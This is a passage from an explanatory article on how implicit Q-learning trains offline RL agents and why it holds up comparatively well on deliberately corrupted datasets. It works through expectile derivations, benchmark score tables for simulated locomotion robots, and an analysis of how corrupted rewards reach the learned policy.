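# Why implicit Q-learning tolerates corrupted offline reinforcement learning data

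## Offline datasets and the four ways to corrupt a transition

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The agent usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to learn how to act from a fixed dataset of past behavior alone. This is appealing in medicine. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that nobody would let a partially trained program treat patients, but hospitals already hold treatment histories.

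The drawback is that an offline agent cannot check its data by acting in the world. The data may contain errors from noisy sensors, human annotators' mistakes, or deliberate tampering, which an agent that keeps acting would have some chance of discovering.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. IQL's training never uses value estimates for actions that are missing from the dataset. In their conclusion, they credited the method with speed, simplicity and strong benchmark scores, and did not mention bad data. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) deliberately corrupted standard datasets and trained a range of offline methods on them. IQL had a higher average score than any of its main rivals.

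### Values and bootstrapping

At each step the agent observes a state s, which for a simulated walking robot is a list of joint angles and velocities. It takes an action a (torques on the joints), receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s'. These four items make up one transition, written (s, a, r, s'), and an offline dataset is a large collection of transitions. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum

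r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

Many methods reach a policy by way of value functions. V(s) is the return to expect from state s onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. Researchers call the learned versions of these functions the critic. One equation ties them together:

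Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')]

Here E stands for the average over the next states to which the action might lead.

The equation also serves as a training rule. An algorithm can take a single transition, compute the target r + γV(s'), and move its estimate of Q(s, a) toward that target, without waiting for the episode to end to add up the rewards. Since V(s') is itself an estimate, this trains one estimate on another, which is called bootstrapping. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) has an example with a row of cells, where the final step gives a reward of 1, all other steps give 0, and γ = 0.9. When the agent first reaches the end, the value of the final step becomes 1. In the next episode, the value of the second-to-last step becomes 0.9, and in the episode after that, the value of the step before it becomes 0.81.

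Errors travel backward along the same route. If the reward of 1 were a recording error, the 0.9 and the 0.81 would also be wrong, even though their own transitions were recorded correctly. Bootstrapping can therefore spread one wrong reward to the targets of every transition that leads up to it, whereas a wrong label in ordinary supervised learning corrupts only one training target.

### Why maximizing over actions fails offline

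The classic algorithm, Q-learning, aims for the best possible policy by assuming the agent will take the best available action in the next state. Its target is r + γ max Q(s', a'), with the maximum taken over all actions a'. This works online but causes problems offline, even when every record is correct.

Suppose the dataset contains two actions for some state s', with true values of 5 and 6, and the critic estimates both correctly. A third action has a true value of 2 and never occurs in the dataset at s', but a neural network returns a number for any input, and here it returns 9. The maximum picks the 9, so a transition that leads into s' with zero reward gets a target of 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 instead of the correct 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. Bootstrapping then passes the excess to earlier transitions. This can happen even if the network's errors do not lean upward overall, because among many unseen actions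 some estimates will be too high and some too low, and a maximum selects from the high ones.

An online agent would try the third action, receive less reward than it expected, and correct the estimate. The offline dataset has no record that could correct it, so the errors accumulate over each round of training, as Levine and colleagues explain. They reproduce an experiment that trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, on a fixed dataset for a simulated runner. SAC's return rose for a while and then fell sharply, and a larger dataset did not generally prevent the fall.

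Offline methods therefore restrain the maximum in one of two ways. Policy-constraint methods keep the learned policy close to the actions in the dataset, while pessimistic methods lower the critic's estimates for unseen actions. IQL is a policy-constraint method that drops the maximum over all actions and trains its critic only on actions in the dataset, which makes it an in-sample method. These methods all assume the dataset is reliable, and it is not obvious how any of them will behave when it is wrong.

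### The corruption test

Yang and colleagues took their data from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. They used three simulated bodies that earn reward mainly by moving forward: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper. For the main results they chose the "medium-replay" datasets, which contain the transitions a SAC agent generated while it was still learning, and so mix clumsy early behavior with fairly competent later behavior.

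The corruption rate c is the share of transitions altered, and the corruption scale ε is the size of the alteration. The main experiments set c = 0.3 and ε = 1, and each run alters only one of the four items in a transition. The four types are observation corruption (a change to s), action corruption, reward corruption, and next-state corruption (a change to s'), which Yang and colleagues call a dynamics attack.

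Every kind of corruption has a random and an adversarial version. The random version adds independent uniform noise to each coordinate of the observation, action or next state, up to ε times that coordinate's standard deviation across the dataset. For rewards, it instead replaces the recorded value with a random number between −30ε and 30ε. Yang and colleagues made this change larger because they had noticed that offline methods tolerate small random changes to rewards.

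For the adversarial version, they first trained an agent on the clean data. They then used gradient descent on its Q-functions to find the altered observation, action or next state with the lowest estimated value, within the same bounds of ε standard deviations. Adversarial reward corruption needs no search because it multiplies the reward by −ε, which flips the sign when ε = 1.

The experiments corrupt only the training data. Each trained policy then runs in an uncorrupted simulator for ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Most earlier work on robust offline reinforcement learning instead trained on clean data and disturbed the agent afterward. The published scores are averages over four random seeds, normalized so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. Four seeds is a small sample, and some of the spreads are wide (IQL on Hopper with random rewards scored 69.7 ± 18.8), so a gap of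 a few points on a single task means little.

In an unbroken recording, the next state of one transition is also the starting state of the following one, so the same measurement appears in the dataset twice. Yang and colleagues corrupt s and s' independently, which means a run can damage one copy and leave the other intact. They argue that offline algorithms commonly load transitions into memory as separate four-part records, and that a fault in storage, transmission or processing can hit any part of a record. They also wanted to compare how vulnerable each part is. Their test does not cover datasets that store each state only once, where changing a next state would also change the following transition's observation.

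The choice matters because a corrupted s misstates where the agent was when it acted, while a corrupted s' misstates where the action led. Levine and colleagues point out that with clean data, training evaluates the critic only at states drawn from the dataset's own distribution, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. One can infer from the equations, though neither paper claims it, that independent noise on s' removes this guarantee. The target r + γV(s') then uses the value of a state from which no recorded transition starts, and where training has therefore never fitted V directly. IQL's safeguard covers unseen actions but not unseen states.

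Later papers have kept much of this protocol. *ADG* (2025), a method for repairing corrupted datasets, uses the same rate, scale and number of seeds, but corrupts either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) uses the same random-noise formulas for agents that go on to learn online. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) instead changes the rule for collecting the data, so that uniformly random actions replace 20%, 30% or 40% of the originals. It also uses tasks from a different benchmark, OGBench, so its success rates are not comparable with the scores below.

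### How IQL and its rivals scored

Behavior cloning, the simplest method in the comparison, uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy the dataset's actions, ignoring reward. CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds a penalty to the Q-learning loss that lowers the values of actions the current policy favors and raises the values of actions in the dataset. EDAC and MSG train an ensemble of Q-functions and use a low estimate wherever the members disagree, since disagreement tends to be larger for unseen actions. EDAC adds a term that keeps the members diverse, while MSG trains each member on its own targets. SQL (sparse Q-learning) is the method most similar to IQL in the comparison, since it also trains its critic only on dataset actions and obtains its policy by weighted copying.

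AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) also copies dataset actions, with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated value. However, its critic still evaluates actions that the current policy proposes. Yang and colleagues cite AWAC as part of the same weighted-imitation family but report no scores for it.

The averages below cover twelve settings, one for each combination of three bodies and four kinds of corruption. "Loss" is the average drop from the same method's score on clean data.

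| Method | Random: score | Random: loss | Adversarial: score | Adversarial: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| Behavior cloning | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |

The low rank of EDAC and MSG is surprising because Yang and colleagues describe ensemble methods as the better performers on clean data. Corruption can also hurt both methods at rates well below 30%. When Yang and colleagues varied the rate on Walker2d, corrupting 10% of the data seriously damaged the performance of both, except when only actions were corrupted.

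Behavior cloning's loss of only 0.4% is weak evidence that it tolerates corruption. The method does not use rewards or next states, so its training data is effectively clean in half of the twelve settings. In the other half, gains and losses cancel. For example, random observation corruption lowered its score on Walker2d from 16.0 to 9.6 but raised its score on Hopper from 19.5 to 21.5. Its overall score was also only about 24 before corruption, so it had little room to fall.

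Averages also obscure large differences in the other methods' scores. On Hopper, EDAC scored 100.8 with randomly corrupted actions but at most 2.6 with randomly corrupted observations, rewards or next states. Of the four kinds of random corruption, only next-state corruption made IQL collapse on Hopper, where it scored 1.3. With the same corruption, it scored 17.7 on Walker2d and 36.7 on HalfCheetah.

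IQL again had the best average of the six methods under random corruption on the "medium-expert" datasets, where half the data comes from an expert. It scored 81.5, compared with 70.3 for SQL and 69.3 for behavior cloning. When the corruption scale was doubled, in tests on Walker2d and Hopper only, IQL kept a wide lead under random corruption (46.6, with SQL next at 25.9) but fell behind CQL under adversarial corruption, 20.8 to 23.6. The version of IQL in these tests outputs a single action per state, while the official code uses a Gaussian distribution over actions. Yang and colleagues found that the Gaussian version generally did worse on corrupted data, so anyone running the official code should probably expect somewhat lower scores.

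One rival, Decision Transformer, beat IQL on average in a supplementary comparison by Yang and colleagues. This sequence model, which predicts actions from a stretch of past states, actions and rewards, averaged 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption. It uses whole trajectories in which each state appears once, so observation corruption and next-state corruption are the same for it, and it never receives a damaged s' beside an intact copy. Its advantage over IQL came mostly from those two types of corruption. With randomly corrupted actions on Walker2d, it scored 10.3, while IQL scored 71.3.

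Avoiding unseen actions cannot be the whole reason for IQL's robustness. SQL also learns from separate transitions, and its critic avoids unseen actions just as IQL's does. Yet SQL lost 45.0% of its clean score under random corruption, a larger share than CQL lost, even though CQL's critic does evaluate unseen actions.

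## How implicit Q-learning trains without valuing unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains V, Q and the policy with separate loss functions, which are measures of error that training reduces. The method remains a common starting point. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a base algorithm partly because so many researchers use it.

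### Starting from the dataset's own actions

The derivation in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* begins with SARSA, an older learning rule that takes its name from the five items it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. In a fixed dataset, the next action a' is simply the one the recorded agent took in s'. The SARSA loss is

E[(r + γQ̂(s', a') − Q(s, a))²]

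where E is now the average over the dataset. Q̂ is the target network, a copy of Q that trails behind it so that the targets do not jump at every update. IQL moves this copy 0.5% of the way toward Q after each training step.

The SARSA loss contains no maximum over actions, so training never uses the network's value for an unseen action. In the earlier example, the target uses the value of a recorded action, 5 or 6, and not the unseen action's false 9. But the mean minimizes squared error, so if the two recorded actions are equally common, training values s' at 5.5. SARSA therefore learns how well the agents that produced the data did on average, including their mistakes.

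Some offline methods accept this. These one-step methods learn the average values, improve the policy once on that basis, and stop. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted the 6 instead, the value of the best action the dataset contains:

r + γ max Q(s', a'), over actions a' that the dataset's agents would take in s'

Computing this maximum directly requires a list of the actions available in each state. An earlier method, BCQ, trained a generative model to propose these actions, but the model can propose actions that are not in the data, so BCQ may still have to value unseen actions. IQL uses only recorded actions, as SARSA does, but changes the error measure so that its estimate is close to the highest of the recorded actions' values rather than their average.

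### Expectiles by hand

The new error measure is the expectile loss:

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

u is an observed value minus the estimate, and 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the observed value is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore weights the squared gap by τ when the observed value is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. The τ-expectile of a set of numbers is the estimate m that minimizes the average loss. At τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and m is the mean.

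Setting the derivative to zero gives a balance condition, which Holzmann and Klar (2015), in *Expectile Asymptotics*, use as an equivalent definition:

τ × (total distance from m to the values above it) = (1 − τ) × (total distance from m to the values below it)

Suppose a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 10. The condition becomes τ(10 − m) = (1 − τ)m, which simplifies to m = 10τ. V is then 5 at τ = 0.5, 7 at τ = 0.7 and 9 at τ = 0.9. Raising τ moves V toward the value of the better action without taking a maximum.

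An expectile is also a weighted mean in which values above m have weight τ and values below it have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.7, the example gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) used this to identify the policy that IQL's critic evaluates. That policy follows the dataset but takes actions better than V more often, and V is its average value. The reweighting toward those actions is fairly mild, at 0.7 to 0.3 (about 2.3 to 1) when τ = 0.7 and 9 to 1 when τ = 0.9.

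V depends on how common an action is as well as how good it is. With nine values of 0 and one of 100, the mean is 10. The 0.7-expectile m satisfies 0.7(100 − m) = 0.3 × 9m, so m = 70/3.4, or about 20.6. This higher estimate is intended if the 100 is the true value of a rare, excellent action, but if the 100 is an error, it moves V about twice as far from the other nine values as it moves the mean.

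Expectiles are therefore not robust to outliers, and the formula treats a rare good action and an erroneous number the same way. Replacing the 100 with 1,000 raises the 0.7-expectile to about 206. The 0.7-quantile, the smallest value that at least 70% of the data do not exceed, is 0 in both cases. Holzmann and Klar list this lack of robustness as a drawback of expectiles compared with quantiles, and Atanane, Mkhadri and Oualkacha (2025), in *An efficient hybrid approach of quantile and expectile regression*, proposed mixing the two losses to reduce it. In an example from *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022), changing only the tail of a distribution left its lower quantiles unchanged but raised every expectile.

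If the odd value is −100 instead of 100, the 0.7-expectile is about −4.5, while the mean is −10. This suggests that IQL's V is less sensitive than a mean to values that are wrongly low and more sensitive to values that are wrongly high.

Kostrikov and colleagues note that they could have derived the method with quantiles. They chose expectiles because they require only a small change to the usual squared error and worked somewhat better in their tests, which used uncorrupted data. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains general-purpose robot policies, keeps IQL's upward-leaning target but instead learns a distribution of values and reads a quantile from it.

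The hand calculations assume several recorded actions for the same state. A walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and velocities, so most states in its dataset have only one recorded action. For these states, V(s) can reflect an expectile over several actions only because a neural network gives similar states similar values, so actions from neighboring states also influence V(s). The original paper explicitly relies on this generalization.

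### Why V and Q have separate losses

The simplest approach would be to apply the expectile loss directly to the SARSA rule, with a single network Q and no V. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this version but reject it. The target r + γQ̂(s', a') varies both because the recorded agents chose different actions in s' and because the same action in s can lead to different next states by chance. A high expectile over these targets therefore reflects lucky transitions as well as good actions.

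Suppose a safe action always leads to a state worth 6, while a gamble leads to a state worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. If we ignore rewards and discounting, the gamble is worth 5 on average, so the safe action is better. An expectile taken over raw targets at τ = 0.9 is 9 for the gamble and 6 for the safe action, so the agent would learn to gamble.

IQL avoids this by averaging over luck first and leaning toward the better actions afterward. The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error:

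L_Q = E[(r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²]

Because a squared error leads to the mean, Q values the gamble at 5 and the safe action at 6. The loss for V then applies the expectile to these averages:

L_V = E[L(Q̂(s, a) − V(s))]

If both actions are equally common in s, then V(s) at τ = 0.9 is 5.9, close to the value of the safe action. The Q loss uses V to compute its targets, and the V loss fits V to the resulting Q-values. In practice, IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller estimate when it updates V and the policy (clipped double Q-learning). *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still describes IQL in this form.

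Later papers have confirmed the reasoning and found cases where it does not matter. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) says the single-network version may be risk-seeking in random environments, but uses it for tasks where the same action always has the same result. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) presents the single-network loss first and adds V only for random transitions. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) trains a variant with only V to use recordings without action labels. It warns that this variant will typically overestimate values in random environments, because without actions it treats all luck as something the agent can control.

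Experimental evidence of this harm is harder to find. The benchmark *OGBench* (2024) includes mazes designed to expose methods that rely on lucky outcomes. Teleporters in these mazes send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of them a dead end. In the teleporter maze with a point-shaped agent, the V-only variant still reached the goal in 45% of attempts, against 24% for the variant with separate Q and V. It also did better in the medium-sized maze without teleporters, 63% to 53%, so it may have an unrelated advantage that hides the harm from its optimism.

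Random errors in r or s' affect the training losses in the same way as ordinary randomness in rewards and transitions. Because of the separation, these errors enter IQL through L_Q, where those that average to zero can cancel before the expectile favors the ones that raise the value estimate. How well they cancel depends on how well the network averages over similar states and actions, since each exact pair usually occurs only once.

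### Which parts of a transition each loss uses

The policy has its own loss, which copies dataset actions with weights that depend on Q̂(s, a) − V(s). The three losses use different parts of a transition:

| Loss | What it trains | Parts of the transition used | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_V | V(s) | s, a | Expectile loss |
| L_Q | Q(s, a) | s, a, r, s' | Squared error |
| L_π | π(a given s) | s, a | Weighted copying |

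The recorded reward r and next state s' appear only in L_Q, so errors in them can affect V and the policy only by first changing Q. Errors in the state s or action a directly affect all three losses.

L_V and L_π evaluate Q̂ only at pairs (s, a) on which L_Q also trains Q. This remains true when the recorded state or action is wrong, since all three losses use the same altered record. The critic may learn a wrong value for the altered pair, but it does not have to extrapolate to pairs outside its training data.

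### What V approaches as τ rises

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the best value obtainable with actions from the dataset:

V_τ(s) → max Q*(s, a), over actions a that the dataset's agents would take in s

V_τ and Q_τ are the exact solutions of the two critic losses for a given τ. Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally, using only actions that the dataset supports in each state.

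The proof has three steps:

1. For any bounded random quantity, the τ-expectile approaches the largest possible value as τ approaches 1. The balance condition shows why: as 1 − τ shrinks to zero, the total distance to the values above m has to shrink to zero too. In the two-action example, m = 10τ approaches 10.
2. V_τ(s) never falls when τ rises. Start from V at a lower setting τ₁ and replace the expectile over the first action with the higher one, τ₂. The result can only stay the same or go up. Then do the same for the action after that, and so on down the whole sequence, until every step uses τ₂ and the expression equals V at τ₂.
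3. V_τ(s) never exceeds the best in-dataset value. An expectile is a weighted average of the values of dataset actions, and no average is larger than its largest member.

V_τ therefore rises with τ and is bounded above, so it converges as τ approaches 1. By the first step, the expectile over actions becomes a maximum in this limit, so the limiting values satisfy the same equation as the optimal in-dataset values. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the two sets of values are equal.

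IQL spans a range of methods, from SARSA at τ = 0.5 to Q-learning restricted to dataset actions as τ approaches 1. The theorem assumes that training minimizes both losses exactly, and it treats the recorded data as correct. If the recorded rewards or next states are wrong, the same proof gives the best value for the environment those errors describe, so it offers no protection against corruption.

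V can also approach its limit slowly as τ nears 1. If one action in a hundred is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, V is only about 0.8 at τ = 0.9 and reaches 5 at τ = 0.99. But a τ close to 1 makes the training problem harder, so the original paper treats τ as a setting to tune. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), raising τ too far lowered IQL's total score on D4RL's locomotion tasks by 16.2%.

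### One good trajectory among 99 random ones

A small maze in the original paper illustrates the benefit of the upward-leaning target. The maze is U-shaped, with one start and one goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. With probability 0.25, a move sends the agent to a random cell instead of the intended one. The dataset holds 1 optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of uniformly random actions.

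A one-step method learns the value of wandering randomly, which takes a long time to reach the goal. Ignoring the random jumps, a direct route of 10 steps is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, while a meandering route of 100 steps is worth about 0.0003. The learned values therefore fall to almost nothing a short way from the goal, where estimation errors obscure them, and the resulting policy was poor.

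IQL with τ = 0.95 produced values close to the true optimal ones, and a much better policy. At each cell it gives more weight to the better recorded moves, and bootstrapping passes the resulting value back one cell at a time. The good moves need not all come from the one optimal trajectory, because random agents also sometimes step in the right direction. IQL can therefore combine pieces of separate trajectories into a route that none of them followed, which researchers call stitching. The random jumps also make separate losses for V and Q matter here, because a jump that happens to land near the goal is not evidence that the move before it was good.

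The same difference appears on larger tasks. In D4RL's Ant Maze tasks, a four-legged robot must learn to navigate a maze from data with few or no near-optimal trajectories. IQL totaled 378.0 over six datasets, compared with 303.6 for CQL and 125.3 for a one-step method. On the locomotion tasks, where the datasets contain many good trajectories, the three methods had similar totals of 692.4 for IQL, 698.5 for CQL and 684.6 for the one-step method.

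Kostrikov and colleagues describe the small maze's dataset as "heavily corrupted by suboptimal actions", but Yang and colleagues use "corrupted" in a different sense. The maze dataset correctly recorded the random agents' actions and the results, although the agents chose badly. Learning from accurate records of bad behavior is the ordinary task of offline reinforcement learning. In Yang and colleagues' later test, a corrupted action record pairs the outcome of one action with a different action.

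### Copying the better actions

The critic assigns values but does not act. IQL obtains its policy by advantage-weighted regression, which maximizes

E[exp(β(Q̂(s, a) − V(s))) log π(a | s)]

Maximizing log π(a | s) alone is behavior cloning, because it raises the probability that the policy gives the recorded action. The difference Q̂(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action, and the exponential turns it into a weight. When the setting β is 0, every action counts equally, and a large β makes the policy concentrate on the actions with the highest values.

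At β = 3, an action with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of about 0.05, an advantage of 0 gives 1, and an advantage of 1 gives about 20. The policy copies the best of these three actions about 400 times as strongly as the worst. Because the weight grows exponentially, the code caps it at 100, which it reaches at an advantage of about 1.54. An action that the critic overvalues by 5 or by 50 then gets no more weight than one with an advantage of 1.54. Kostrikov and colleagues took the cap from an earlier one-step method and did not present it as a defense against bad data.

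For two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels out of the ratio of their weights, which depends only on the difference between their Q-values. Errors in Q therefore change which action the policy prefers. As long as no weight reaches the cap, an error in V(s) changes only how much the state counts in training.

The weights also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every advantage by 10 and turns a weight of 20 into one far above the cap. For the locomotion tasks, the original paper therefore divides rewards by the gap in return between the best and worst trajectories in the dataset. Kang and colleagues found that leaving out reward normalization lowered IQL's score by 17.2%, the largest drop among the changes they tried.

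The original paper used different settings for different groups of tasks. The last column follows from the cap of 100.

| Tasks | τ | β | Advantage at which the weight reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d) | 0.7 | 3 | 1.54 |
| Ant Maze | 0.9 | 10 | 0.46 |
| Robot hand and kitchen tasks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 9.21 |

Weighted copying uses the critic cautiously. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) kept the critic fixed and compared ways of turning it into a policy. Their main alternative to weighted copying (advantage-weighted regression) adjusts the policy directly toward actions with higher Q-values, with a behavior-cloning term to keep it near the data. This alternative matched or beat weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's critic, it scored 101 against 71 on a HalfCheetah-like task with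 exploratory data, but 52 against 53 on Hopper. However, it has to evaluate Q at actions the policy outputs, which may not be in the dataset. IQL gives up some performance on clean data to avoid this.

Even so, the trained policy can choose an unseen action. The original IQL policy is a Gaussian, a bell curve centered on one preferred action. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the dataset contains both, the best-fitting bell curve may be centered between them, sending the robot into the obstacle. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues identified this problem and replaced the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which can represent several separate good actions.

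### The policy does not feed back into the critic

Neither L_V nor L_Q contains the policy π, so a policy that fits the data badly does not affect Q or V, and one can discard it and train another from the same critic. In AWAC and most other actor-critic methods, the critic's targets depend on actions chosen by the policy, so a flawed policy leads to flawed targets, which in turn make the policy worse. IQL still trains Q and V on each other's estimates, so errors in rewards or next states can still spread between them.

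This separation lets the policy train either after the critic has finished or alongside it. The pseudocode in the original paper trains the policy afterward, while the official code trains everything together. Kang and colleagues measured a 16.3% drop in performance when they trained the policy afterward, although in theory the order should matter little. The critic's updates are the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the policy's training, where joint training exposes the policy to a series of changing weights instead of one final set.

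## Corrupted rewards

A corrupted reward enters IQL only through the target for Q, and the resulting error can weaken at each step as it passes to V and the policy.

### From a false reward to the policy

Suppose a dataset holds 100 very similar transitions, each with a reward of 3, and a recording fault changes one of the rewards to −20. The target for that transition is now 23 too low. If the network gives all 100 transitions the same Q-value, minimizing the squared error sets that value to the mean of the targets, which is only 0.23 too low. The expectile loss then fits V to the averaged Q-values rather than the outlier. The remaining error slightly changes how strongly the policy copies each recorded action. Even a large error at this stage only makes the policy copy the wrong recorded actions, whereas a method that searches for the action with the highest Q-value may settle on one that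 is not in the dataset.

This account is an inference from the loss functions, and it depends on averaging over similar transitions. The average is much less accurate under the random attack in the 2023 test than with one bad record in 100, because the attack replaces 30% of the rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. Where the true reward is 3, the recorded rewards have a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of about 9.6. The standard error of the average is about 0.3 with 1,000 similar transitions and about 1 with 100, but with only four it is about 4.8, which is more than the true reward.

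Averaging also fails if the network memorizes individual rewards. If Q reproduced every false reward exactly, roughly 14% of transitions would reach the maximum copying weight of 100 and together hold more than 90% of the total weight. Since the attack picks its transitions at random, the policy would in effect clone a random sample of the dataset and should score about as well as behavior cloning.

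The scores show that this is not what happened. Behavior cloning scored 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper, while IQL scored 65.3 and 69.7 with randomly corrupted rewards. The critic's size may have helped. Yang and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 70,000 parameters. A network that small cannot easily fit each false reward individually in a dataset of several hundred thousand transitions, though a larger one might.

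Yang and colleagues also found that reward corruption barely changed the distribution of the Q targets after training, probably because a single reward is a small part of its target. A steady reward of 3 adds up to a value of 300 at γ = 0.99, so a false reward between −30 and 30 shifts the target by about a tenth at most. A false next state can change V(s'), which is much larger than the reward.

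### What the attacks do on average

If the critic averages well, what matters is the mean of the recorded rewards. The random attack keeps 70% of the rewards and replaces the rest with noise whose mean is zero:

0.7r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r

The adversarial attack multiplies 30% of the rewards by −ε:

0.7r + 0.3 × (−εr) = (0.7 − 0.3ε)r

This is 0.4r at ε = 1 and 0.1r at ε = 2. It falls to zero at ε = 7/3 (about 2.33) and is negative above that. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy doesn't change. Below ε = 7/3, therefore, neither attack changes the optimal policy in expectation. Above it, the ranking reverses, so the policy that looks best in the data is the worst.

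IQL still degrades well before the sign changes, because its policy weights depend on the size of the advantages as well as their order. If rewards shrink to a fraction k of their true size, then Q, V and the advantage Q − V all shrink by the same factor. The weight becomes exp(βk(Q − V)), which is equivalent to lowering β to βk. With clean data and β = 3, an action with an advantage of 1 gets about 400 times the weight of one with an advantage of −1. The ratio falls to 67 at k = 0.7, to 11 at k = 0.4 and to 1.8 at k = 0.1. At k = 0 all weights equal 1, which is behavior cloning.

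The table compares this derivation with IQL's scores on the medium-replay datasets. The two middle columns assume a true reward of 3.

| Attack | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 1 | 0.7r | 9.6 | 4.6 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 0.7r | 19.0 | 9.1 | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 0.4r | 2.7 | 2.3 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
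| Adversarial, ε = 2 | 0.1r | 4.1 | 13.7 | 22.9 | 24.7 |

Doubling the scale of the random attack doubles the noise but leaves the mean at 0.7r, and IQL loses fewer than ten points on each task. Doubling the scale of the adversarial attack cuts the mean from 0.4r to 0.1r, and IQL's score falls almost to that of behavior cloning. The amount of noise alone cannot explain this drop, because the random attacks add more noise.

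These four results fit two explanations equally well. The weights may have become too similar to separate good actions from bad ones, or the noise may have obscured the little remaining signal. A larger β would restore the contrast between the weights but would also amplify the noise by the same factor. IQL's usual reward normalization has a similar effect, since the gap in return between the best and worst trajectories shrinks along with the rewards.

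### IQL and its rivals with the same false rewards

IQL's advantage over other methods is smaller for rewards than its overall average suggests. These are the medium-replay scores at ε = 1:

| Method | HalfCheetah, random | Walker2d, random | Hopper, random | HalfCheetah, adversarial | Walker2d, adversarial | Hopper, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 42.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 42.6 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
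| CQL | 32.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 | −1.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 |
| SQL | 41.7 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 42.9 | 78.1 | 57.9 |
| EDAC | 38.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 40.3 | 57.3 | 21.2 |
| Behavior cloning | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

With random rewards, CQL matched IQL on Walker2d and Hopper. It fell behind only on HalfCheetah, where its scores varied widely between seeds (32.6 ± 19.6). Flipping the signs of the rewards hurt CQL more, and on HalfCheetah it learned nothing useful.

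EDAC collapses on Walker2d and Hopper when the rewards are random. This may be partly because its policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, which can include actions whose values are overestimated, and its critic then uses those actions in its targets. That can't be the full explanation, because CQL does the same and does not collapse.

SQL, which also trains its critic only on dataset actions, scores slightly higher than IQL in all three adversarial settings. But at ε = 2, SQL drops to −0.3 on Walker2d and 0.6 on Hopper, while IQL stays a few points above behavior cloning. CQL does about as well as IQL on these tasks, scoring 28.4 and 22.9.

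On the medium-expert datasets with random rewards, IQL scored 93.4 on HalfCheetah, 110.7 on Walker2d and 78.6 on Hopper, while EDAC scored 51.8, 35.0 and 0.7. CQL was slightly behind IQL on the first two tasks. It was ahead on Hopper, with 90.8, though IQL's score there has a spread of 31 points. IQL tolerates corrupted rewards much less well in mazes that give a reward only at the goal.

### Good policies from meaningless rewards

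Perhaps IQL does well with false rewards because these datasets hardly require rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced all the rewards in a dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods, including IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer.

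Some of the agents did well even with corrupted rewards. Hopper's true reward is higher when the robot stays upright and moves forward, so the negated reward penalizes both. Yet ATAC, a strongly pessimistic method, scored 91.5 on the "medium" Hopper dataset with negated rewards, compared with 84.8 with the true ones.

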